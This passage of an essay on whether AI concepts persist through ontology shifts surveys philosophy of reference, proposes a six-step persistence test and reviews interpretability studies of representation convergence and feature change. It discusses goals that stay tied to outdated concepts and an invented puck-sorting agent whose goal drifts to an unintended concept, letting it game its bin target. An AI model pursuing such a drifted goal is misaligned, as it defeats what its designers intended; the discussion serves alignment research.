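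People's values can diverge as they learn more, even if they share every concept. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example in *Science-informed normativity* (2022). Two people begin with nearly the same moral rule against coercion. Both adopt a better model of the mind, in which a person consists of several "subagents" with different aims. One subagent sometimes pressures the others by producing strong guilt, and the old rule doesn't specify whether this is coercion. One person decides that the rule covers only the coercion of others and continues to force themselves to do the right thing. The other decides that internal coercion is also bad and gives their "morality" subagent less power.

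Both people understand both versions of the concept, so neither has a translation problem in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. They disagree about which one to value. The old concept of coercion fits two successors equally well, as the seventeenth-century concept "degree of heat" did. Physicists with better information about heat can use both successors for different purposes, but a moral rule has to determine what to do when its successors conflict.

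Ngo has also suggested that some values may not survive a full understanding of what they refer to. Someone who opposes betting may find it hard to keep opposing it after concluding that every decision is a kind of bet. People might similarly stop valuing happiness if a complete theory of the mind did not need the concept. A commenter replied that happiness belongs in useful models of human beings, and that future decision-makers who chose models without it would be failing to respect what people want.

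Another commenter argued that real values always survive, just as people still cared about one another after learning that they are made of atoms. On this view, a value that seems to disappear was either a means to something else or a rough description of something that does exist. The claim is hard to test, because one can always say that a value that failed to survive was never real. Critics described a robot that values only conscious pleasure and then discovers that no being in its universe is conscious. The commenter agreed that the universe would be worthless to this robot but said that its values would not have changed. The robot's concept survives in that it still knows what it wants, but it no longer has a goal it can pursue.

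### Whether the goal follows the concept

A concept can survive an ontology shift while the goal that used it becomes attached to something else. Suppose a system's goal depends on an internal signal that responds to trees. As the system learns, it develops a more accurate signal and uses that one for all its predictions. Its model now represents trees better, but the goal may still depend on the old signal. Even if the two signals agree in 99% of ordinary scenes, a planner that looks for whatever produces the strongest response from the old signal may well find a scene where they disagree.

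Learning tends to correct concepts more reliably than goals. A system with a poor concept of a tree makes wrong predictions, which it can use to improve the concept, but a system whose goal refers to the wrong thing can predict everything correctly, so no prediction error would correct the goal. On AXRP, Armstrong cited Soares's related warning that, at some point, an AI system's capabilities may generalize much more easily than its goals. This is partly why Armstrong considered concept extrapolation central to AI alignment.

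Yudkowsky raised a similar concern in his response to Wentworth. Even if a short translation of human values into an AI system's ontology existed, he doubted that machine learning could reliably point the system toward it, and he guessed that more of their disagreement was about this. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of his hopes is to find the part of a system that searches for plans and connect it directly to the right concept. That would require the concept to be present in a form people could locate, a stronger condition than being computable from the system's latents.

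A system's goals may not have to match human ones perfectly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the worry, central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that machine learning produces a tangle of strange drives that lead to good behavior in training and catastrophic behavior in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. The essay takes this worry seriously but finds it less troubling than they do, especially for systems of intermediate capability that could help with safety research. A small mismatch does less damage when a system chooses among familiar plans that people can check. It becomes more dangerous as the system searches a wider range of plans, because the system is then more likely to find one that its concept and the human concept would classify differently.

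## What would count as evidence that a concept has persisted

Someone who claims that a concept has survived an ontology shift could mean any of three things. The new model may contain the same information, so that one could compute the old concept from its latents. Something in the new model may play the same role in prediction and planning as the old concept did. Or the concept may still refer to the same things in the world. For an everyday concept like "tree", all three usually hold together, but the history of science includes cases where only some of them do, so a test for one can mislead about the others.

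### Information, role and reference

Two theories can contain the same information without positing the same things. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, compares two theories of the geometry of spacetime. One has variables only for points and a basic relation for three points lying on a line. The other has variables only for lines and a basic relation for three lines meeting at a point. Two distinct points can stand in for a line in the first theory, and two crossing lines can stand in for a point in the second, so every statement in either theory translates into the other without loss. LeBrun concludes that the theories describe the same world, and that what a theory's variables range over is not a reliable guide to what the theory is committed to. By the same reasoning, a new model with no variable for lines may still have kept the concept of a line.

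A concept's role can survive even when its new counterpart is a different kind of thing. A full description of the roughly 10²⁴ atoms in a small box of fluid takes six numbers per atom. Fluid dynamics describes the same box with a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and pressure. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behavior, not simply all the atoms taken together, and that it counts as real because theories that include it explain and predict so much. In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to certain large-scale waves in the distribution of the particles. Someone searching the atomic model for the fluid would therefore need to look for a pattern rather than an object.

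Two speakers can use the same word to refer to different things even when everything inside them is the same. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid with a different chemical formula, XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from water. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth would have had identical thoughts about "water", but Putnam holds that one was referring to H₂O and the other to XYZ. On this view, people introduce the word by pointing at samples, and it applies to whatever is really the same liquid as those samples. Chemists can discover later what makes two samples the same, so the word can keep its referent while the theory changes. If Putnam is right, finding out what a model's concepts refer to requires knowing which samples the model learned from as well as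 examining its internal variables.

### Reference through a change of theory

Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, replies that this account suits gold better than water. "H₂O" covers ice and steam, but chemists in 1750 considered water essentially liquid. Modern chemists can pick out what they meant by adding that the molecules are closely packed and in rapid motion. But once a definition needs two properties, someone has to decide which properties are essential, and pointing at samples was supposed to avoid that decision. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam, having rejected some of the philosopher Saul Kripke's commitments, no longer has a notion of "same substance" general enough to guarantee reference across theories.

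Galileo's "heaviness", his word for whatever causes bodies to fall as they do near the ground, raises a similar problem. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, lists several candidates for what it refers to, including a property of the falling bodies, a force between massive bodies and the curvature of spacetime. Pointing at falling bodies doesn't settle which one is meant. If pointing were enough, the word would also have referred to something however wrong Galileo's theory was, since presumably everything that happens has a cause. Rivat proposes that a term refers successfully only if one can specify its referent within the range of conditions where the theory predicts accurately. The reference is probably stable if the core description would stay much the same under many plausible, more comprehensive theories. People can check this before the shift, as they can with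 the conditions for a natural latent.

Kuhn claims more broadly that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no common language can fully express both. A historian can learn the older vocabulary, as one learns a foreign language, and still be unable to translate it. Kuhn describes two ways students might learn Newton's term "mass". One student accepts "force equals mass times acceleration" as part of learning the word, then treats the law of gravity as a discovery about the world. Another accepts the law of gravity first and treats the force law as the discovery. They agree about every ordinary case, which hides the difference between them. But if the Moon's orbit turned out not to fit Newton's theory, the first student could consider changing only the law of gravity, and the second only the force law.

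Hoefer and Martí, in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, answer that a change in meaning need not break reference. The worry assumes that a description determines what a term refers to, whereas they think the term's causal history does. On this account, Niels Bohr's early theory could have been wrong about electrons and still have been about them. However, their defense of scientific realism leaves out fundamental physics, where Kuhn's best-known example comes from. *Meaning spaces* quotes Kuhn's point that Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass is convertible with energy. Kuhn denies that they are the same quantity even at low speeds, where both can be measured in the same way.

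According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there may be no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that the term then "partially" refers to both. Newton's "mass" could refer to rest mass, which does not depend on a body's speed, or to relativistic mass, which is the body's momentum divided by its velocity. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg when it moves at 60% of the speed of light, so it has less rest mass but more relativistic mass than a stationary body of 1.1 kg.

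*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* applies the same idea to the word "heavier" before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight. A 3 kg stone on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg stone on Earth but only about half the weight, so there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense. If one stone has both more mass and more weight, it is definitely heavier. This suggests that a concept can persist where its possible successors agree and be indeterminate elsewhere, so a persistence test should report the range of cases over which the concept persists rather than a plain yes or no.

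### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Researchers often look for a concept in a neural network with a probe, a small separate model that they train to read the concept from the network's internal activity. A probe can be right 95% of the time without detecting the concept, simply by always answering "absent" when the concept is absent from 95% of the examples. Success on the training examples is even weaker evidence, because a linear probe that reads 1,000 numbers can usually fit any yes-or-no labels for 1,000 examples, including random ones.

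A probe that succeeds on new examples may be powerful enough to work out the concept from raw information that the network merely passes along. The network may also contain the concept in a readable form but never use it, like the simulation that writes the temperature to a log file.

### A protocol in six steps

The following protocol addresses these weaknesses by pairing each measurement with a control.

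1. Define the concept in the old model. Before examining the new model, researchers write down how the old one assigns the concept's values, and on which data. Otherwise they could pick whichever new variable fits best and call it the successor. As a control, they run the later tests on the old model too, since a concept that was never there cannot persist. If several definitions fit the old data equally well but conflict on the new data, this counts against the persistence of any single concept.

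2. Show that a real shift occurred. The new model should predict better than the old variables can even after researchers refit them to the new data, just as a two-dice model beats every single-die model. The control is a copy of the old model that gets the same amount of extra training on old data only. If the refitted old variables predict equally well, the agent has only changed its beliefs. That result does not count against persistence, but it makes the test uninformative about ontology shifts.

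3. Measure the conditional entropy of the old concept given the new latents. Researchers train a decoder to assign probabilities to the concept's values, then test it on unseen data. Each example costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct value. With enough data, the average cost cannot fall below the true conditional entropy. A low cost therefore shows that the information is present, while a high cost may only mean that the decoder is poor. The control is a guess based on the concept's frequency alone, which costs 0.29 bits on average for a concept present in 5% of cases. If even large, well-trained decoders do no better than this guess, the information has probably gone.

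4. Limit the power of the decoder. Researchers begin with the simplest decoder and record how the cost falls as they allow larger ones. They apply the same decoders to the raw input, to an untrained network of the same design and to random labels. The concept may become readable only with a decoder that could read it equally well from the raw input. In that case the new model has kept the data but has not organized it around the concept.

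5. Intervene on the representation. Researchers change the activity that the decoder reads, for example from "tree" to "no tree", and see whether the network's predictions and choices change accordingly. The controls are a random change of the same size and a change to an unrelated concept. If the intervention has no more effect than these, that is evidence that behavior does not depend on the representation. The network may hold a second copy of the concept, however, so researchers should look for other copies and change them too before drawing this conclusion.

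6. Test cases where the old and new theories classify differently. People first decide how they want the concept to apply to cases like the stone on the Moon, and only then look at the network's answers. The control is a set of equally unfamiliar cases on which the possible successors agree, because errors on these would suggest a general difficulty with novelty. If the network handles the controls well but follows a successor that nobody intended, the concept has not persisted in the sense people cared about.

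Steps 3 and 4 test whether the concept carries the same information, step 5 whether it plays the same role, and step 6 whether it has the same referent. A shared referent is the hardest of these to establish because it requires finding cases that distinguish one possible referent from another, and no test available in 1750, for example, would have distinguished water from XYZ.

### Learners that share their data

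Finding the same concept in many networks is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same data. Suppose each network has a 20% chance of appearing to have a concept that it lacks. If these errors were independent, all ten networks in a group would make the mistake only about once in ten million trials. But suppose the error comes from the data, perhaps because every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. All ten networks may then learn to detect grass instead of cows, and the chance that they are all wrong is still 20%.

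The new model in a persistence test may start with the old model's weights, so a signal for the old concept could be a leftover that further training would erase. Researchers can check for this by training another new model from scratch, preferably on data from different sensors.

Hoefer and Martí's discussion of viruses gives an example of more independent evidence. Biologists can see viruses with microscopes, grow them in cultures and follow the diseases they cause. If viruses did not exist, a dozen or more kinds of evidence would all have to be misleading, and a fault in one kind of instrument would not explain that. A concept that several networks learn from photographs, sounds and touch would have somewhat similar support, though less if the same people had chosen all the data.

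### Recovering concepts from network features

The protocol looks for a known concept in a network, while other methods try to discover a network's concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of active features at a time. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that the same autoencoder can find very different features in the same data when it starts from different random settings. They treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether even unlimited data could determine the concepts.

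Without further assumptions, the values of a network feature often don't determine when a hidden concept is present. In one of Squires and Ravikumar's examples, a feature takes the values *u* and *v* equally often. One explanation is that the concept is present half the time, and the feature is *u* exactly when the concept is present. Another is that the concept is present three-quarters of the time and produces *u* in two-thirds of those cases, while its absence always produces *v*. Both explanations predict the observed frequencies exactly. But when the feature is *v*, the concept is certainly absent under the first explanation and has a 50% chance of being present under the second.

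Squires and Ravikumar prove that some assumptions remove this kind of ambiguity. One set of assumptions is that all the candidate models add the same kind of noise to a signal, that different values of the concepts always give different signals, and that the noise never makes two different distributions of signals look the same. Under these assumptions, any two models that predict the same features have concepts that translate into each other, though the translation may mix several concepts together. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes to the concepts that satisfy both the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and those about how they produce features.

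Suppose a network's features are weighted sums of two independent concepts, A and B. If both follow the same bell curve centered on zero, then A + B and A − B, suitably rescaled, are also independent and follow that same curve, so no amount of data can show which pair is the original. If A and B are instead coin flips worth +1 or −1, their sum and difference are not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not. We can then recover A and B from the data, except for their order and signs. For concepts with suitable distributions, this partly answers Jenner, Lang and Chan's worry that learners might track arbitrary weighted sums of quantities.

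*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing several classes of observations, provided the classes are diverse enough. The result does not assume particular kinds of concepts or a particular formula for how concepts produce observations. When the classes are not diverse enough to identify every concept, the result can still guarantee that the learner can identify some of them.

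In a persistence test, this ambiguity affects interventions more than probes. A linear decoder can recover A from A + B and A − B by adding them. But an experimenter who mistakes A + B for a single concept and changes it will alter both A and B. Researchers should therefore repeat step 5 with features from several training runs and check that the effects agree.

### A simulated example

The results in this example are invented. An agent sorts pucks in a simulated world where nothing can move faster than 10 meters per second. Half the pucks have a rest mass of 1 kg and half 2 kg, and the agent's goal is to fill a bin with heavy ones. During its original training, every puck moves slower than 1 meter per second, so rest mass and relativistic mass differ by at most about half a percent. The agent then sees much faster pucks and learns a new model based on energy and momentum.

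Step 1 already gives a warning. "Heavy" could mean a rest mass above 1.5 kg or a relativistic mass above 1.5 kg, and the old data fits both definitions. They conflict for 1 kg pucks that move faster than about 7.5 meters per second. The remaining steps give these results:

| Measurement | Invented result | Invented control |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error for fast collisions | 1% with the new model | 14% with the old variables refitted; 35% after extra training on slow pucks only |
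| Cost of reading "heavy" for unseen slow pucks with a linear decoder | 0.06 bits | 0.74 bits from an untrained network; 1 bit from guessing |
| Sorting decisions that change after an intervention on "heavy" | 91% | 4% after a random change of the same size |
| 1 kg pucks faster than 7.5 m/s that the agent puts in the bin | 86% | 5% of 1 kg pucks at 5–7 m/s; 97% of 2 kg pucks faster than 7.5 m/s |

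The last row shows that the goal now follows relativistic mass. The controls rule out general confusion about fast pucks, because the agent sorts them correctly whenever the two definitions agree. Without the last row, a researcher would report that "heavy" had persisted, because the new model differs from the old one in more than its parameter values, a simple decoder can read the old concept from it, and the agent uses that concept to sort.

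If the designers wanted pucks that are hard to stop, the agent has extended the concept well. But if they wanted as much material as possible, this is a failure, because the agent could now fill the bin with light pucks by speeding them up first. Suppose a linear decoder can also read the rest mass of fast pucks with a penalty of only 0.08 bits. The new model then contains both successors in an accessible form, and the designers could reconnect the goal to the one they meant.

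## What experiments on trained networks have found

Experiments on real networks usually cover only one or two steps of a persistence test. Many compare separately trained networks. These provide evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis, but no network in them changes its ontology. Others follow a single network through training, fine-tuning or a long prompt, which is closer to the case of an agent whose model changes.

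### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network represents each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers called an embedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns how networks arrange their inputs rather than which concepts they have.

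Each network has its own format, so one can't compare the numbers in two networks' embeddings directly. Researchers instead compare which inputs have similar embeddings in each network. For every input, Huh and colleagues found the *k* inputs with the most similar embeddings in one network, did the same in the other, and counted the overlap:

score = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbors) / k.

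Identical arrangements score 1. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, unrelated arrangements score about 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had more similar arrangements than those that performed poorly. Huh and colleagues then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, so the two kinds of model agreed on fewer than two neighbors out of ten. They left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment.

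They expected convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and partly because larger networks are more likely to find the best representation. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, some networks of this kind arrange their embeddings so that the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

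PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a|b) / P(a)].

If a dog appears in 1% of all scenes but in 8% of the scenes near a leash, the PMI of "dog" and "leash" is 3 bits. If every event produces exactly one image and one description, the probabilities are the same for images as for descriptions, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same similarities. This assumption plays the same role as agreement on observables in the translation theorem. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models.

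### Correcting the scores for chance

Two networks can get a high similarity score for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons, both of which raise scores more for larger networks. The first affects measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar the same pair is in the other. Random embeddings get higher CKA scores when they contain more numbers, and some of the models use 8,192 numbers to represent each of only 1,024 inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks offer 100 chances of a lucky match, and two 30-layer networks offer 900.

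To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images no longer had the right ones, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded as the new zero point:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the raw score is below the threshold.

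A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, for example, becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

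You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that comparing the neighbor score with CKA changes two things at once, because the neighbor score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, and counts how many of the 1,023 links two networks' trees share. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

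This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The new score would therefore be expected to correlate strongly with the neighbor score, and it did, with a correlation of 0.968.

The results on distance from You and colleagues are more informative. The researchers weighted each shared link by how closely the two networks agreed about its length. When a 10% disagreement cut a link's weight to about 0.39, the average scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbors and 35% for trees. When a 1% disagreement cut the weight by about as much, both fell below 6%. The tendency of larger models to agree more also faded. A stricter measure was bound to lower the scores, but that alone doesn't explain the weaker trend.

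### Broad categories and fine detail

Even how often two models agree on an input's nearest neighbors depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Among 1,024 images, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. With millions to choose from, a vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

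Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Back into Plato's Cave*. As they enlarged the collection from 1,024 image-caption pairs to 15 million, the ten-neighbor score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself did not cause the drop. The score for images and text stayed stable when the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction may also concern only broad categories.

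Koepke and colleagues then checked whether stronger language models still match vision models better. For recent models, scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer predicted a closer match, although the trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks.

Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. On ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs, longer captions improved the match, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ordering of distances was only 51–58% of the level for two vision models. Most of this agreement lay in three broad directions of variation. For photographs within a single category, however, agreement reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models, which fits less well with the idea that only coarse structure is shared.

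Concepts can be translatable between two networks even when the networks' neighbor score is low. Suppose both networks record a car's exact pose and make, but one gives pose ten times as much weight as make and the other does the reverse. A car's nearest neighbors would often differ between the two networks, yet a linear decoder could compute either network's embedding from the other's. Neighbor scores measure how networks arrange information, whereas step 3 of a persistence test checks whether the information is there at all.

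The theory of natural latents would predict something like Koepke and colleagues' results. An image and its caption usually both reveal that there is a car, so that fact is close to redundant. The car's exact pose is visible only in the image, so the theorem does not guarantee that a model of captions will contain it.

### Noisy captions, untrained networks and shared data

Noise in the captions can also distort comparisons between models, because language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) expresses a CKA score as the product of the alignment between the average representations of scenes and a reliability factor for each type of data. If the alignment were 0.6 and the reliability factors were 0.9 for images and 0.5 for captions, the observed score would be 0.27. Correcting for reliability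 changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with model size. Larger models may therefore appear to converge partly because they represent captions more consistently.

Shuffling the captions tests whether two networks' embeddings are related, but testing whether learning created the relation requires a comparison with untrained networks, as in step 4. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that training makes the models less similar, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and the statistics of language.

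These figures show that a CKA of 0.6 alone is not evidence of shared learning. They don't show that training removes shared concepts, because untrained networks may match in trivial ways, for instance by giving similar embeddings to sentences that contain the same words. The result also depends on the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which compares displacements between embeddings, found almost no similarity between untrained networks.

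Overlapping training data is harder to rule out. According to *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), the GPT, Llama and PaLM language models all learned from Wikipedia, books and parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Comparing vision models with language models reduces the direct overlap, but the images and text may come from the same websites. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* describes separating shared data from the shared structure of the world as an open problem.

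*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection to inferring a shared reality from similarity scores, which it argues cannot solve the "disjunction problem". Suppose a signal in a network responds to cows and to brown horses at dusk. It might represent cows and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "cow or brown horse at dusk" and never be wrong. Two networks with the same signal would match perfectly under either reading. The paper suggests looking at what networks do with their representations in tasks, which is closer to steps 5 and 6.

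### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

If two networks have similar enough structures, we should be able to translate between their embeddings without being told which ones represent the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that does this for text encoders. It uses an adapter for each encoder and a shared translator to map the embeddings into a common space.

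To test a translation, one can compare it with the second encoder's actual embeddings of 8,192 texts and see how highly the right text ranks. For translation into the format of an encoder called GTR, the results were:

| Method | Average cosine similarity to the right embedding | Right text ranked first | Average rank of the right text |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Optimal transport, a standard way to match two sets of points | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
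| Naive baseline | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

The method in the second row almost never identified the right text, even though its translations had a seemingly good average cosine similarity of 0.70. A persistence test therefore needs a more demanding measure than average similarity.

Picking out one of 8,192 equally likely texts takes 13 bits of information. An error rate of 1% leaves a conditional entropy of at most about 0.2 bits, so vec2vec preserves nearly all the information needed to identify a text. This is strong evidence for step 3, but it doesn't show which individual concepts the translation preserves or whether either encoder uses them.

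The method also shows that matching by structure, which de Blanc tried on corridors of four and five cells, can work with much larger models. The symmetries that could mislead de Blanc's method evidently did not cause serious problems here. But both encoders learned from text, and the training and test texts came from the same collection. Koepke and colleagues point out that attempts to match images with text without paired examples have succeeded only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories.

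### Following features through training

A single network that changes during training is closer to the agent in the original problem. Researchers can follow it with a crosscoder, which extends a sparse autoencoder to several snapshots. The crosscoder learns one list of features for all the snapshots but gives each feature a separate vector in each snapshot. If a snapshot doesn't contain a feature, training the crosscoder shrinks that feature's vector there to almost nothing, so the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

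In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 snapshots of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published many intermediate versions. The snapshots run from the start of training to its end at step 143,000. Some features existed before any training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000.

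Most of these later features were present in more than 60% of the 32 snapshots, which means at least 20. Only 21 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed then and appears in 20 of them was present almost continuously. As a check, the researchers trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the features' directions grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87, so a feature that is strongly present according to the crosscoder is usually easy to detect with a linear probe.

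A typical feature's direction after step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction before, and it rotated slowly from then on. A probe that reads a concept from one snapshot may therefore fail on a later one even though the concept is still there. The abrupt turn at step 1,000 is weaker evidence of this than the slow rotation, because most of these features barely existed before then. Their earlier directions may be little more than noise, and two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The slow rotation better supports the idea that a concept can remain the same while its representation changes.

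Ge and colleagues also found that features occasionally split. A few very active features had the same meaning and similar directions but responded to slightly different patterns, so the crosscoder listed them separately.

One experiment tested which features matter in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not "desk". Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Step 5 requires this kind of intervention. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Later, three features that detect phrases like "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, each became the most important in turn. The model therefore relied on different features at different times to find the subject.

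### Same ability, different features

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, examined this kind of turnover more closely. They estimated how much removing each feature would weaken a model's preference for the correct verb form, then compared the effect across three snapshots:

share for a snapshot = |effect in that snapshot| / sum of |effects| in all three.

A feature with equal effects in all three snapshots has a share of one-third in each. The following features come from a version of Pythia with a billion parameters, after it had learned from 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words):

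| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on detectors for particular words or word fragments, and later more on grammatical categories. Its accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion and then stayed about the same, but its important features kept changing.

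A test of behavior alone would have missed this change, and a test of one feature could have led to the wrong conclusion that the model no longer distinguished singular from plural subjects. For a concept like "plural subject", researchers need to look for whatever currently plays its role. These results bear on step 5, although the effects are estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each feature. The shares also don't show how large an effect is, and people used some judgment in labeling the features from examples.

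Concepts also merged. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early snapshots had separate features for similar grammatical patterns in different languages, and the languages shared more features in later snapshots. One feature detects words like "who" and "that" in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Hindi and Arabic, whose agreement rules are more complex, shared fewer features with the other languages. Bayazit and colleagues describe groups of features and individual cases but don't report what share of features persisted overall.

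### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a finished model a smaller amount of further training, for example to turn it into a chatbot. A crosscoder can compare the two versions and sort their features into those both share and those only one has. This sorting can misclassify a shared feature as belonging to only one version, or the reverse.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how a crosscoder can make a concept look new in the chat-tuned model even though the original model also has it. For example, the original model might represent the concept with a combination of two features, while the crosscoder gives the chat model a single feature for it. Counting "new" features can therefore overstate how many concepts are new.

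A crosscoder can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports tests on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, where success meant finding a feature that could steer the new behavior. Earlier crosscoder methods succeeded on four to six of the models. The new variant, which reserves part of its capacity for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, succeeded on all ten. So even if an earlier method finds only shared features, the old concepts may have changed in ways that matter.

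### A new structure in the prompt

A network's representations can also change while it reads a prompt, even though its weights stay fixed. In *ICLR*, a study of representations that language models learn from context, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They listed the words along a random walk between neighboring squares and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B. The list contains no description of the grid, but a model can predict which words may come next if it infers which words are neighbors.

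To see whether the model's internal geometry matched the grid, the researchers averaged the recent representations of each word and measured the distances between neighbors:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², with the sum running over pairs of neighboring words i and j.

Here *hᵢ* is the average representation of word *i*, and E falls as the representations of neighboring words move closer together. With enough context, a plot of the representations looked like the grid. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a later one, matching their positions on the ring.

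Llama's accuracy rose slowly until the prompt reached a critical length, shortly after E had reached its minimum, and then rose quickly. Simple copying doesn't explain this pattern. If words were drawn at random from a set of 25, any given word would have a 90% chance of appearing within the first 57, so a model that succeeded whenever it had seen the current word before would improve steadily on about that schedule.

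Park and colleagues also tested words that already have a strong structure, such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a ring. When the prompt put the days in a different order around a new ring, the old ring remained in the two directions along which the representations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order, so the old structure persisted without determining them. A probe for the ordinary order of the week would have succeeded, but learning whether the model still used the old ring would have required intervening on it.

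In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models can use such new structures for anything else. They reproduced the main effect in four other models. The models predicted valid next words reliably when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The internal geometry was about equally good in both cases.

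In a harder task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The frontier reasoning models of early 2026, which write out intermediate steps, succeeded sometimes but not reliably. Lepori and colleagues describe the new geometry as largely inert, like a temperature that a simulation records in a log file but never uses. The new geometry would pass steps 3 and 4 of a persistence test and often fail step 5.

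### Teaching people concepts from AlphaZero

Most of these networks learned from data that people produced, but AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it is a better source of concepts that people might lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from it and represented each with a set of example positions. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and improved at solving such positions.

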